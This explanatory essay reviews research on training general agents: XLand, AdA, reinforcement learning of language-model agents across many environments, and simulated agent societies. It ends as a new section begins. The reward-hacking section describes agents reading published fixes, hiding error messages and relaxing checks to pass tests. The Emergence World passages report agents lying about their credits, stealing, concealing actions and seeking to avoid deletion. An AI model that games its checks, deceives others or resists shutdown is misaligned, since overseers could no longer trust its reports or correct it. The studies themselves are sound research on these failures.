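Hide-and-seek had one reward rule, but in 2021 DeepMind tried training a single agent on hundreds of thousands of them. DeepMind (2021) saw it as a limitation that even AlphaZero, its program for several board games, had to train separately on each game. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepMind's solution, a 3D world called XLand in which a program generates the tasks.

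A task has three parts: a landscape of floors and ramps with objects on it, a goal for each player, and the other players. The program builds goals from about 200 simple relations, such as "I am holding the purple sphere" or "the opponent can see me". Writing each relation as φ, a goal might be

g = (φ₁ and φ₂) or (φ₃ and φ₄ and φ₅).

The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step when its goal g is true, and a game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes of play. The agent sees its own goal but not the other players' goals or its reward, so it has to judge from what it observes whether it has succeeded. With goals made of three alternatives, each combining three relations, the rules allow more than 10³⁷ different two-player games.

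Most random tasks are too hard or too easy to teach an agent anything, for the same reason that an agent learns nothing from a bug it always or never fixes. So before training on a task, the system ran ten trial episodes and kept the task only if:

- the agent did not already score highly on it,
- the agent reliably did better than a player acting at random, and
- the random player did badly.

DeepMind trained five generations of agents in its simulated world, XLand. Each later generation began by imitating the best agent of the previous one and played against it. DeepMind rewarded the first two generations for meeting a goal, then undoing it, then meeting it again, which got them to start interacting with objects. According to DeepMind figures quoted in *DeepMind generally capable agents emerge from open ended*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, each agent in the last generation experienced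 200 billion steps over 3.4 million tasks. At XLand's speed, that is about 845 years of play.

This agent needed more than a variety of tasks. Without the filter on tasks, the score at the tenth percentile of tasks, a measure of how an agent does on its weaker ones, fell by about 65%. Early in training, agents without the filter or the reward for undoing goals learned nothing useful. This gives Ngo some support, since the same space of tasks could produce a capable agent or a useless one, depending on the path training took through it.

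Stooke and colleagues mainly tested the final agent on 11,746 generated tasks, using games and worlds they had kept out of training. The agent earned some reward on 95% of these tasks, and the team found that all the tasks it failed were impossible, for instance because it had to make an opponent hold an object. Earning some reward takes only one successful step out of 900. A much stronger result is that the agent averaged 585 out of a possible 900 on 42 tasks the team wrote by hand. Some of these were versions of familiar games that it had never played, including capture the flag.

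The hand-written tasks also show the limits of the agent's ability. In one, it had to reach an object on a raised floor with no ramp, a layout that the program generating the training worlds never allowed. The agent threw things around until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues caution that the agent may have been looking for a hidden ramp, or may have had a habit of moving things around when it was stuck. It failed when a task needed several ramps.

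The agent also failed when a chasm lay between it and its target. It fell in and couldn't get out, and no training world had contained a place like that. In another task, it had to work out how a player following it responded to its movements so that it could lure that player onto a particular floor, but it did not try.

After 100 million more training steps (half an hour of computing, or about five months of play), the agent could now reliably lead its follower to the right floor. Across a range of hand-written tasks, this extra training raised scores from 39% to 77% of the maximum, while agents given only this much training, from scratch, reached about 9%. Earlier training helped far more here than in hide-and-seek. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the obvious explanation is that practice on many games produced skills that were less tied to any one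 of them.

### AdA

DeepMind's next system, AdA (Adaptive Agent), gets several tries at a new task, whereas the XLand agent mostly had to get it right the first time. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, describes an expanded XLand with rules for how objects react with each other. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both may vanish and a purple cube appear. The designers can hide these rules from the agent, which then has to discover them by experiment. The team estimates that there are more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks.

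Each try lasts between 10 and 40 seconds. Then the world resets, but AdA keeps its memory, so if a combination destroyed something it needed, it can avoid that combination next time. Its weights stay frozen during the test. Reinforcement learning over a huge number of tasks had already made the network good at using its memory, so that it tries things out early and exploits what it has found later. This blurs the distinction between agents that improve through their weights and agents that improve through their notes, because AdA's gains during a test were all in memory, but long training gave it the ability to make them.

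On hand-written tasks that it had not seen, AdA adapted within minutes, about as fast as human players who had practised in XLand. This excludes AdA's training, whose first four billion steps alone amount to about 17 years of play, and the years the human players had already spent learning about objects. Adaptation also depended on the type of network. Networks that could look back at particular past moments adapted to these tasks, but a plain recurrent network, which compresses the past into a running summary, could not.

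### How general was this?

XLand's 10⁴⁰ tasks all combine the same few parts, with the same controls, physics and coloured shapes. A large number of combinations doesn't guarantee broad learning, just as studying the roughly 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders of a pack of cards wouldn't teach anyone chess. DeepMind tested both of its agents in XLand.

Within this family of tasks, the agents handled new combinations of familiar parts about as well as anyone could have hoped in 2021. Results were mixed on tasks just outside what the generator could produce, and the ramp and the chasm are typical examples. The agent could improvise when a familiar object was missing, but not when a basic assumption of its training was false. These experiments did not test whether any of this would carry over to a game with different controls and visuals. The hide-and-seek results are discouraging, since those agents struggled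 to reuse a skill even with the same boxes.

The experiments support the limited claim that long reinforcement learning over varied tasks can produce agents that are competent at new tasks of the same kind and that learn somewhat different tasks much faster than a beginner. They don't show that such training produces general agency, in the sense of pursuing goals in new kinds of environment.

### Why there was no language or culture

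None of these agents learned to talk, and they had little chance of doing so. The hide-and-seek agents could move, grab and lock, but had no separate channel for messages. XLand's agents received goals in a kind of code. A reader of the LessWrong post *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained* warned against thinking of these goals as language, since the network's design already matches their structure. The agents similarly lacked world knowledge, because an agent can't learn what a hospital is from a world of cubes and pyramids.

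The agents showed some social behaviour. In hide-and-seek, hiders fetched separate boxes for a shared fort. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. In XLand, later versions of the agent avoided conflict more often when playing with copies of themselves, although this did not increase their average reward in that game. But the world reset after every episode, so a custom could carry over to the next episode only through the agents' weights.

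Each XLand generation learned from the one before, which was the closest these agents came to cumulative knowledge. Learning this way helped, since the fifth generation did better than the fourth even when the fourth trained for just as long. But researchers chose the teacher and arranged the training. Leibo and colleagues describe human culture as a loop that runs without such direction. A growing population competes for limited resources, someone finds a better method, others copy it, and the population grows again. AdA could follow a recorded demonstration, which is a small part of what copying requires, but it lost its memory at the end of each task and had no other agent to pass its knowledge to.

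There are three plausible explanations for these limits, and they have different implications for what more training could do.

Too little computing power is the weakest of these explanations. Larger training runs did matter, and AdA improved with bigger networks and longer memory. But more computing power would not have added a seventh strategy to a game that allowed only six, and XLand contained no words for agents to learn, even over hundreds of years of play. Computing power probably mattered indirectly, because richer worlds take more of it to simulate.

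The simplicity of the worlds explains more. The agent fell into the chasm because its training had no chasms, and the same reasoning probably applies to language and lasting institutions. But richer worlds may not be enough. Animals constantly compete in a world richer than any simulation, and Leibo and colleagues accept that autocurricula should apply to animals as much as to humans. Ngo also doubted that simulations would soon allow very flexible tool use, which he thought might have been important in human evolution.

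The remaining issue is the agents' lack of prior knowledge. A commenter on Ngo's post described language as a chicken-and-egg problem, because speaking with meaning and listening for it are each useless until somebody else does the other. Evolution took a very long time to solve this problem, and a model trained on human text never faces it. The commenter thought GPT-3 had already picked up many human-like concepts from text alone.

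Simple worlds are the direct reason these agents had no language, and making the worlds richer would have been a very slow remedy because the agents started without knowledge. Neither explanation shows that human text is necessary in principle, because human ancestors managed without it. Human text is a very large shortcut, but agents trained on it may only replay what people have written.

### Pretrained agents in games and generated worlds

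DeepMind has since built an agent on a pretrained model instead of training one from scratch. In *SIMA 2*, Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues (2025) present what they call a generalist agent for virtual worlds, which draws on Gemini, Google's family of pretrained models. According to NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, it can navigate and solve problems in several different 3D worlds. Julian Togelius, who studies games and AI at NYU, called the result interesting and noted that earlier attempts to train one system to play multiple games had not succeeded. His remark does not apply to XLand, whose games all look alike and use the same controls. SIMA 2 moves between separate worlds and works in real time from the picture alone, which Togelius called "hard mode". He was open-minded about what the result might mean for robots.

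Pretraining gives agents roughly what the earlier ones lacked. A person can tell a pretrained agent what to do in ordinary words, and the agent has some idea of what a ladder or a campfire is for before it uses one. Voyager's success in Minecraft had already depended on such knowledge, whereas the XLand agent would have had to learn by trial and error that trees give wood.

Starting from a language model makes results harder to interpret. Stooke and colleagues controlled which games their agent had trained on, but a language model's training text covers much of the internet and may include guides to a game the model has never practised as an agent. Any test of what the practice added therefore needs worlds that nobody has written about.

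Generated worlds could help with that. Genie 3, which DeepMind announced in August 2025, produces a 3D world from a text description and lets a user or an agent move around in it. This also partly solves the shortage of environments that worried Leibo and Ngo, because people can now create a world by describing it, without a team of programmers. But a generated world doesn't come with a score. Something has to propose tasks and decide whether the agent has done them, and if a language model does both, the agent can only learn what that model is able to judge. Agents could also learn to exploit the generator's mistakes. Hide-and-seek agents learned to surf on boxes because of one quirk in a hand-written simulator, and a world that a model generates as the agent moves probably has many more quirks.

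It is also unclear whether the supply of environments still limits progress. Some people now expect better reinforcement learning environments to make language models improve faster than the existing trend, an argument close to Ngo's in a new setting. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro just one more RL scale* mostly rejects this, though it notes that the existing trend is already fast.

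## Does long reinforcement learning turn language models into general agents?

Technology companies now train language-model agents on tens of thousands of tasks, often with other agents building the tasks and grading the attempts. This is much closer to long autonomous training than anything known about how the model inside AutoGPT was trained. So far, it has made agents much better at the kind of work they practise. Practice in a single environment helps them little in others and can even make them worse there, but practice in hundreds of environments seems to carry over to some extent.

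### How the training works

Most researchers use some version of group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the default algorithm for training on rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. It adds one step to the scoring in the leap-year example. After subtracting the group's average reward, the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Researchers call the result the attempt's advantage. For attempt i in a group of N, it is

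Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_N)) / std(R₁, …, R_N)

Suppose four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. The successful rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.43, about −0.58.

More generally, if a fraction p of the group succeeds, each success gets √((1 − p)/p) and each failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)). A single success among 16 attempts gets +3.87, while each of the 15 failures gets only −0.26. A rare success therefore has a strong effect on the weights, which helps when the success is genuine.

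Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, write the quantity that training then tries to increase as

average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref),

where the average covers every action in the group's rollouts. The ratio ρ divides an action's probability under the current weights by its probability when the model took it. The clip limits how far one batch can change the model. If ε is 0.2 and a successful rollout contains a command that the model had a 10% chance of writing, there is nothing to gain from pushing that chance above 12%. The last term is a penalty for drifting away from a reference version of the model, and β sets its size. Companies vary the details. For example, the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi subtracts the average in much of its training but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

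Every action in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the successful agent opened twenty irrelevant files before it repaired the date function, the update makes opening those files more likely too. Such errors tend to cancel out over many attempts, because agents that fail also open irrelevant files. But in a longer attempt, more actions share a single reward, so credit assignment (working out which actions led to the reward) gets harder.

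### Why the model must already succeed sometimes

As in the leap-year example, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. A model that succeeds with probability p has at least one success in 16 independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. This is 81% for a model that succeeds once in ten tries and 1.6% for one that succeeds once in a thousand, so the stronger model can learn from the task about fifty times as often. Tasks can also be too easy, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed. For a model that succeeds 99% of the time, this happens in 85% of groups.

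Large batches help a model find rare successes, up to a point. In the training run that *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes, Xiaomi's model attempted 1,568 tasks 16 times each before every update, about 25,000 attempts in all. If its success rate were one in a thousand on every task, it would still solve about 25 tasks per update. At one in a million, it would succeed about once every 40 updates.

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek dealt with this partly by filtering practice tasks. An agent generated a large set of them for the model in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), and the company kept only those that the model had solved at least once in 100 attempts. DeepSeek had also prepared the model with prompts that asked for reasoning and tool use together, so that it would combine them at least occasionally and reinforcement learning could then strengthen the behavior.

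Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can fail without enough preparation. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model that at first almost never succeeded in WebShop, a simulated shop, or SciWorld, a text simulation of a laboratory. Twenty updates of reinforcement learning raised its success rate in WebShop to 34.4%, but even extensive reinforcement learning left it near zero in SciWorld. There, the team had to train it on expert demonstrations first, which raised its success rate to 18%, and reinforcement learning then added 20 percentage points.

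The calculation above doesn't fully explain this failure. Before the demonstrations, the model's measured success rate in SciWorld was 3.1%, so a group of 16 attempts should contain at least one success about 40% of the time. Perhaps the successes came from a few easy tasks, and the rate on all the others was close to zero. If so, an average success rate can be a poor predictor of how much a model can learn.

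### What makes the training long

Training can be long because each attempt is long, because there are many updates, or because there are many environments. Xiaomi's run was long mainly because its attempts were long. They averaged between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, and the system allowed up to a million.

A timeline of Xiaomi's run covers 30 updates, or about 750,000 attempts. These updates used roughly 80 to 110 billion tokens, less than 0.4% of the 30 trillion tokens in the larger model's pretraining. The hide-and-seek agents, which started from random weights, took about 25 million episodes just to learn to build forts. A language model seems to need far less practice than an agent that starts from random weights, though each attempt takes much more compute.

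Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the larger of its two models. Generating the model's attempts took 44% of the money, updating the weights took about the same, and grading the attempts took the remaining 13%. By the end of 2025, DeepSeek had already spent more than a tenth as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, and it reported that performance had kept improving as the reinforcement learning budget grew.

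On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, Xiaomi's larger model rose from 58.4% to 72.6% during the run, and its smaller model rose from 48.7% to 65.7%. The larger model failed about a third fewer tasks by the end. This gain is substantial, but the model could already do well over half the tasks before the run. Much of that ability came from pretraining, and Xiaomi had also trained the model on recordings of agents at work. The figures come from Xiaomi, which wants people to use the models.

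### Does adding environments help?

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes adding tasks from adding environments. A new task gives the agent a different goal, while a new environment changes what the agent can do, what it observes, how the world responds or what feedback it gets. By this definition, fixing a thousand bugs in the same calendar program would be a thousand tasks in one environment.

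DeepSeek-V3.2 trained on about 85,000 agent tasks, of which about 50,000 involved searching the web and about 25,000 involved repairing software. Most of the variety in environments came from 4,417 general tasks, about 5% of the total, set in 1,827 environments that an agent had built.

One of these tasks was to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel, attraction or restaurant, on a budget that depended on the price of the second night's hotel. To make such a task, the building agent:

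- collected data, for instance on hotels and restaurants, and stored it in a database,
- wrote tools for looking things up in the database,
- proposed a simple task, along with a program that solved it and a program that checked the answer, and
- made the task harder step by step, adding tools if the existing ones were not enough.

This partly solves the "problem problem" that worried Leibo and colleagues. The building agent could only set tasks for which it had produced a solution that passed its own check. But checking a trip plan is much easier than finding one, so the tasks could still be hard. An experimental version of DeepSeek's model solved only 12% of 50 sampled tasks, and the best of its competitors solved 62%.

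DeepSeek says its agents improved at tasks outside the environments they trained in. Its model scored 45.9% on MCP-Universe and 35.2% on Tool-Decathlon, two tests of tool use with tools that were not in its reinforcement learning. The best of the other open models in the comparison scored 35.6% and 17.6%. These results are encouraging, but the models also differed in pretraining, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much reinforcement learning contributed.

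Experiments that change only the number of environments are more informative. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four kinds of tool-use task rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with 1,978 synthetic ones. Most of the gain came from the first 500 environments. The web search score rose from 7% to 47%, which seems to account for about half of the average gain. In *Agent World Model* (2026), training on 10 environments made the model much worse, probably because it adapted too closely to them. Training on 100 made it substantially better, and training on 526 helped further.

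The claim about long training therefore seems to depend a lot on the environments being varied. Training on ten environments harmed one model, while training on hundreds improved both. However, the environments in *Agent World Model* all have the same basic form, a database behind a set of tools that the agent calls, and the tests also mostly involve calling tools. Like XLand's tasks, the tests may mostly be new combinations of familiar parts.

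Real use can supply some of the missing variety. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek turns failures reported by its employees into new environments, so that the model can train on its weak points. This probably makes the agent more useful, but it also makes the training less autonomous, because people have to use the model and notice what goes wrong.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

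The gains so far could mean that reinforcement learning teaches models new abilities, or that it makes them more reliable at what they could already do some of the time. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model with success rate p has a pass@k of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Reinforcement learning can make a model far more useful while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 1%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average score on a single attempt has risen from 10.5% to 45%. But if each model gets 256 attempts per problem, the base model will almost certainly solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model can solve only A.

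Yue and colleagues (2025) compared base and trained models over many attempts. According to the summary in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), standard training with checkable rewards often improved success on a single attempt but did not increase, and sometimes reduced, the range of problems a model could solve given many attempts. This happens because every attempt fails on problems just beyond the model's ability, so the algorithm gets no learning signal from them.

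*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that training can move the limit if something else first makes the hard problems partly solvable, such as a curriculum that builds up to them. The other main evidence that the limit can move is ProRL (2025), which reported gains from prolonged training. These findings are compatible with those of Yue and colleagues. If practice on moderately hard problems raises success on very hard ones from one in a million to one in a hundred, the model can start learning from the very hard ones directly, but a short run might stop before that happens.

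People often cite DeepSeek-R1 (2025), an earlier reasoning model, as an example of training that produced something new. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* describes its "aha moment", when the model began to reflect on its own reasoning without being asked to. But human text contains many examples of people noticing mistakes in their own working, so the model could have learned the behaviour in pretraining, and reinforcement learning could have made it do this regularly.

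Pass@k can also overstate the base model's ability, because a correct final answer among hundreds of attempts may be a lucky guess, especially when the answer is a short number. Guessing is much less of a problem when the task is to write a working program.

For agents with long tasks, the distinction between new abilities and more reliable ones matters less than it appears to, because errors compound. If a task has 500 steps and any mistake causes failure, an agent that gets 95% of steps right would finish about 7 times in a trillion attempts, so no realistic number of attempts would show that it could do the task. If training raised its accuracy to 99.9% per step, it would finish 61% of attempts, even if it had gained no new ability at any individual step.

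The agent would have to learn this reliability on shorter tasks, because at first it would never succeed at the 500-step task and so would have no successes to learn from. That seems feasible for work like software repair, where large jobs consist of many small ones. This approach is much less promising if the task needs an idea that the base model never produces. So the findings of Yue and colleagues are weak evidence against the view that training can make agents competent at long tasks, but stronger evidence against the view that it will take them well beyond what people have written down.

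### Do the gains carry over to other environments?

The most direct way to find out is to train an agent in one environment and test it in others. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, did this with two small open models in five text environments. WebShop and the household simulation ALFWorld are familiar from the AutoGPT tests. SearchQA involves answering questions with a search engine, TextCraft involves crafting items as in Minecraft, and BabyAI is a simple grid world. These are the scores of the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters, in per cent:

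| | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| Trained in WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| Trained in SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| Trained in TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| Trained in ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| Trained in BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

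Training raised the model's score in the practised environment by 41 points on average and in the other environments by 3.4. Scores in the other environments rose in 15 of 20 cases, so there was some transfer. But about three fifths of the total gain in those environments came from BabyAI, where the model had scored highest before training and which lists the valid actions at every step. Without BabyAI, the average gain in the other environments was under two points.

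The clearest success was training on SearchQA, which raised the model's WebShop score by 18 points. The untrained model tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search bar. After practising with the search engine, it searched for the important details and picked out information from the results better. Although the two environments look different, both require searching, and that skill carried over.

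Training in BabyAI had the opposite effect, cutting the WebShop score from 28.6% to 10.3%. Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on BabyAI's list of valid actions and then struggled to choose actions without one. This is plausible, but it can't fully explain the results, because the smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, improved in WebShop after the same training, from 15.3% to 28.4%. Its ALFWorld score fell instead, from 13.2% to 4.5%.

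Learning carried over very well to harder tasks in the same environment. After training only on the easier half of WebShop's tasks, the larger model's score on the harder half rose from 17.4% to 77.5%. This result can be misleading on its own, because success on new tasks in a familiar environment doesn't show that reinforcement learning produces a general problem-solver.

Liu and colleagues got a less encouraging result. They trained their 8-billion-parameter model separately in each of four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes without getting them stuck. When they started from the version trained on demonstrations, training raised the score in the practised environment by between 20 and 61 points. Scores in the other three environments fell in all twelve comparisons, by about four points on average.

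Part of this was probably forgetting. The model had only recently learned to use WebShop and SciWorld, so further training elsewhere may have overwritten some of that learning. The demonstrations protected performance in the environments they covered. In Sokoban, which they didn't cover, training in ALFWorld or WebShop cut the score by about a third with the demonstrations but raised it slightly without them. Companies that prepare their models with recordings of agents at work may face the same trade-off.

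The harm also varied by training environment. Training in ALFWorld lowered performance elsewhere by an average of 6.7 points, and training in SciWorld lowered it by 2.2. Training in Sokoban did less harm than training in the more realistic ALFWorld, so realism doesn't seem to be what matters. Liu and colleagues suggest that environments preserve general ability better when they require long plans and give the agent a lot of information to sort through. Four environments are too few to establish this, so the researchers tested part of the idea by adding irrelevant text to the observations. For example, an agent looking for an apple in a kitchen might also read about a monitor showing a shopping page.

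The distractions mostly reduced the drop in scores after training. In eight of the nine comparisons of this kind, agents still finished below their starting level. The exception was agents that had practised in WebShop. The distractions raised their ALFWorld score from 17.0% to 25.8%, which was higher than before any of this training.

These two studies trained small models in one environment at a time, so they are a poor guide to what a company would get from training in thousands. Their results fit with *Agent World Model*, where training in ten environments hurt performance and training in a hundred improved it. A model trained in one environment can do well by learning its quirks, which become less useful as the number of environments grows.

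An agent can also gain breadth by training in more environments. When Xi and colleagues trained a model in all five environments, one after another, it did about as well as a model trained on a mixture of them, and it mostly kept its earlier skills. An agent trained this way could eventually cover most of the work people want done. It would look general to its users, though it might still do badly in an environment unlike any it had trained in.

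Changing the scaffold, the program around the model, is a milder test. Xiaomi trained its models in several simple scaffolds and tested them in three others, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The average DeepSWE score in these three rose from about 50% to 66%, so the improvement was not tied to one particular scaffold, though the tasks were still the same kind of software repair. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats variety in scaffolds as a separate way to scale up training, alongside tasks and environments.

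None of these experiments took two copies of a model, trained only one in, say, hundreds of varied software and office environments, and then tested both on an unfamiliar kind of work, such as a game with new rules or a long negotiation.

### What reward hacking does to further training

More training helps only if the reward keeps measuring the right thing. *MiMo-V2.6* describes agents that were supposed to repair old versions of well-known programs. Asked to fix a bug in pytest, a tool for testing Python code, one agent installed a later release and read the developers' fix there. Another looked up the history of its bug report. A human programmer might sensibly do the same, but an agent rewarded for this gets better at finding published fixes, which won't help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

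Xiaomi tried to remove these ways to cheat before training. It deleted later versions of the code and leftover files, cut off network access, and had a separate agent search the environments for any that remained. That agent found many that the company's clean-up had missed, and the searching and repairs continued until it could find no more. During training, a grading agent set the reward to zero whenever it confirmed a hack. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the run.

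That rate is low, but Xiaomi measured it itself, and it leaves out any hacks the grader missed. Even 2% could matter a lot if the hacks were still rewarded. Suppose an agent solves a hard task honestly in 0.1% of attempts and cheats successfully in 2%. A group of 16 attempts then has a 28% chance of containing a successful hack and only a 1.6% chance of containing an honest solution. A lone hack would get the same large advantage as a lone honest solution. Cheating is therefore most likely to take over on tasks at the edge of an agent's ability, which are also the tasks it can learn most from.

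Some bad habits are harder to classify as hacks. When Xiaomi trained agents without the grader that compares attempts, the agents increasingly hid error messages, relaxed checks and added code for situations that might never arise. These changes made the tests more likely to pass but left the code harder to maintain. Attempts also quickly grew longer, and more of them hit the length limit, which made it hard to keep improving the pass rate. With the grader, the pass rate kept rising through 52 updates, and the agents' code changes tended to be smaller and more precise.

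Better grading can therefore keep training useful for longer, but the graders are also language models. For general office tasks, Xiaomi used an earlier stage of the same model to judge the less clear-cut parts of an answer. Such a grader may share the blind spots of the model it judges, as when GPT-4 criticised its own plans in AutoGPT. Tests and other fixed checks don't share those blind spots, which is probably one reason most of the training is on software. Long training is likely to work less well in areas such as management or diplomacy, where it may take years to find out whether a decision was good.

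## What happens when language-model agents live together in a simulated world?

The best-known simulated societies of language-model agents use frozen models, so these studies test the effects of interaction and memory but provide no evidence about training.

Experiments in simulated worlds are relevant to the claim that many agents running together form societies nobody designed. So far, the agents clearly influence each other and sometimes maintain a convention or a rule. But the prompts, the tools and human-written text explain much of the behavior that has looked most like social invention.

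### Smallville and Project Sid

Park and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, put 25 agents in Smallville, a small town in the style of the computer game The Sims, and ran it for two simulated days. The agents used a version of the model behind ChatGPT. Most of the novelty was in the scaffold, which had three parts:

- Memory. The scaffold wrote everything an agent noticed into a long list of short, dated sentences. Before each action it looked up the memories with the highest total of three scores. Recency fell with every hour since the agent last used the memory. Importance was the model's own rating, from 1 for brushing one's teeth to 10 for a break-up. Relevance measured how close the memory was in meaning to the current situation.
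- Reflection. When the importance of recent events added up to a set threshold, which happened two or three times a day, the model drew general conclusions from them, for example that a neighbour was devoted to his research. These went into the same list, so later reflections could build on them.
- Planning. The model outlined the agent's day in a few blocks, divided them into hours and then into minutes, and revised the plan when something unexpected happened.

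When an agent runs into its former partner, its memory of yesterday's break-up outranks its memory of this morning's breakfast, because the break-up is more important and relevant, though slightly less recent. Ranking memories this way let the agents carry news from one conversation to another. In the most famous example, an agent that ran a café invited others to a Valentine's Day party, and five of the twelve invited agents turned up. The spread of the invitation was emergent, but Park and colleagues had written the intention to hold a party into the host's description.

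The start-up Altera ran a much larger simulation in *Project Sid* (2024), which placed groups of ten to more than a thousand agents in Minecraft. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents took up specialised roles, managed resources together and spread a religion during a run of four hours, or twelve days in the game. The religion was Pastafarianism, a parody dating from 2005, and Altera had made some agents its priests at the start. As in Smallville, the agents spread an idea that people had given them.

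### Emergence World

To study what happens over weeks, Akkil and colleagues built five copies of one town, put ten agents in each and ran each for 15 days. Four of the towns each used a single model for all their agents (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini). The fifth mixed the models, with two agents each on Claude and GPT-5-mini and three each on Grok and Gemini. The team chose these models partly for their cost, and they were not each company's best.

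The town has more than 40 places, New York's actual weather, live news and access to the internet. Each agent has three kinds of memory: a log of events that the scaffold writes and the agent can search, a diary that the agent writes and rereads, and a record of its relationship with every other agent. Each agent also has more than 120 tools. About 30 are always available, about 40 appear when they seem relevant to what the agent is doing, and up to 50 work only in the right place or situation, such as a research tool that works only at the library. Three tools let agents punch each other, steal credits and set buildings on fire, and their descriptions warn that these acts are illegal.

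Agents lose energy constantly and die if it reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. To earn them, agents describe their achievements to the others, who vote on which agents deserve grants. Agents can also propose laws, new tools, and adding or removing agents. A proposal passes with 70% of the vote. The proposer's vote counts automatically, so a law in a town of ten needs six more supporters.

Akkil and colleagues say they ran each set-up "several times" but don't give a number, and they report one run per town that they considered representative. They say the broad outcome was the same each time and that the results do not support a ranking of the models. They work for Emergence AI, which, according to Verdict, builds autonomous agents and orchestration systems for businesses. The company used the results to call for stronger guardrails on agents, so it has a commercial interest in how people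 read the results.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 237 | 15 |

The crime totals for Gemini, Grok and GPT-5-mini are company figures reported in *Grok-powered AI society collapsed in 4 days in experiment by Emergence AI* (Donmez, 2026). The other numbers come from the paper.

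The crimes in Grok's town seem unlikely to fully explain why all its agents died within four days, although *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) reports the two together. Gemini's agents committed about 4.6 crimes per agent per day, almost exactly the rate in Grok's town over those four days, and all ten survived. Agents in this world die when they run out of energy or when the others vote to remove them, so Grok's agents probably died mainly because they failed to look after themselves. GPT-5-mini's agents committed hardly any crimes, but they also died out within a week because they did not do what was necessary to survive.

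Claude's town was the most orderly. Its agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% were in favour, although the prompt tells agents not to vote for everything. Akkil and colleagues class any rate above 85% as rubber-stamping. The town also had the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, an agent told others that it had no credits left and would shut down without their help, when it still had some according to the records. An agent can therefore deceive others without using a forbidden tool. The count overstates the difference from other towns, because an agent that told the same lie to five neighbours added five cases, and Grok's town lasted only a few days, which left less time for cases to occur.

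The researchers' labels for the outcomes also don't fully match their definition of collapse, which is fewer than half of the agents surviving to the end. Three towns collapsed by that definition, but in their summary the researchers use the label only for Grok's town. They label GPT-5-mini's town "dysfunction" and the mixed town "complexity".

Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports that the researchers think the models turned to crime because they had enough time to develop distinct personalities. The records of Grok's town don't fit this explanation well, because the first punch came within hours of the start and five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day.

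In September 2026 the company released results from a second version, Emergence World 2. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes seven identical worlds that ran for 16 days with models including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. This time the researchers staged shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. They say agents gave in to social pressure, accepted false information without checking it, voted to "kill" another agent, tried to conceal their actions and developed a language that people found hard to follow. When agents believed humans might end the experiment, they looked for ways to survive deletion.

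These are the company's claims, and they are hard to assess without knowing how often each thing happened. It would also help to know how the same agents behaved without shocks, since agents in the first version lied and stole without them.

### TerraLingua

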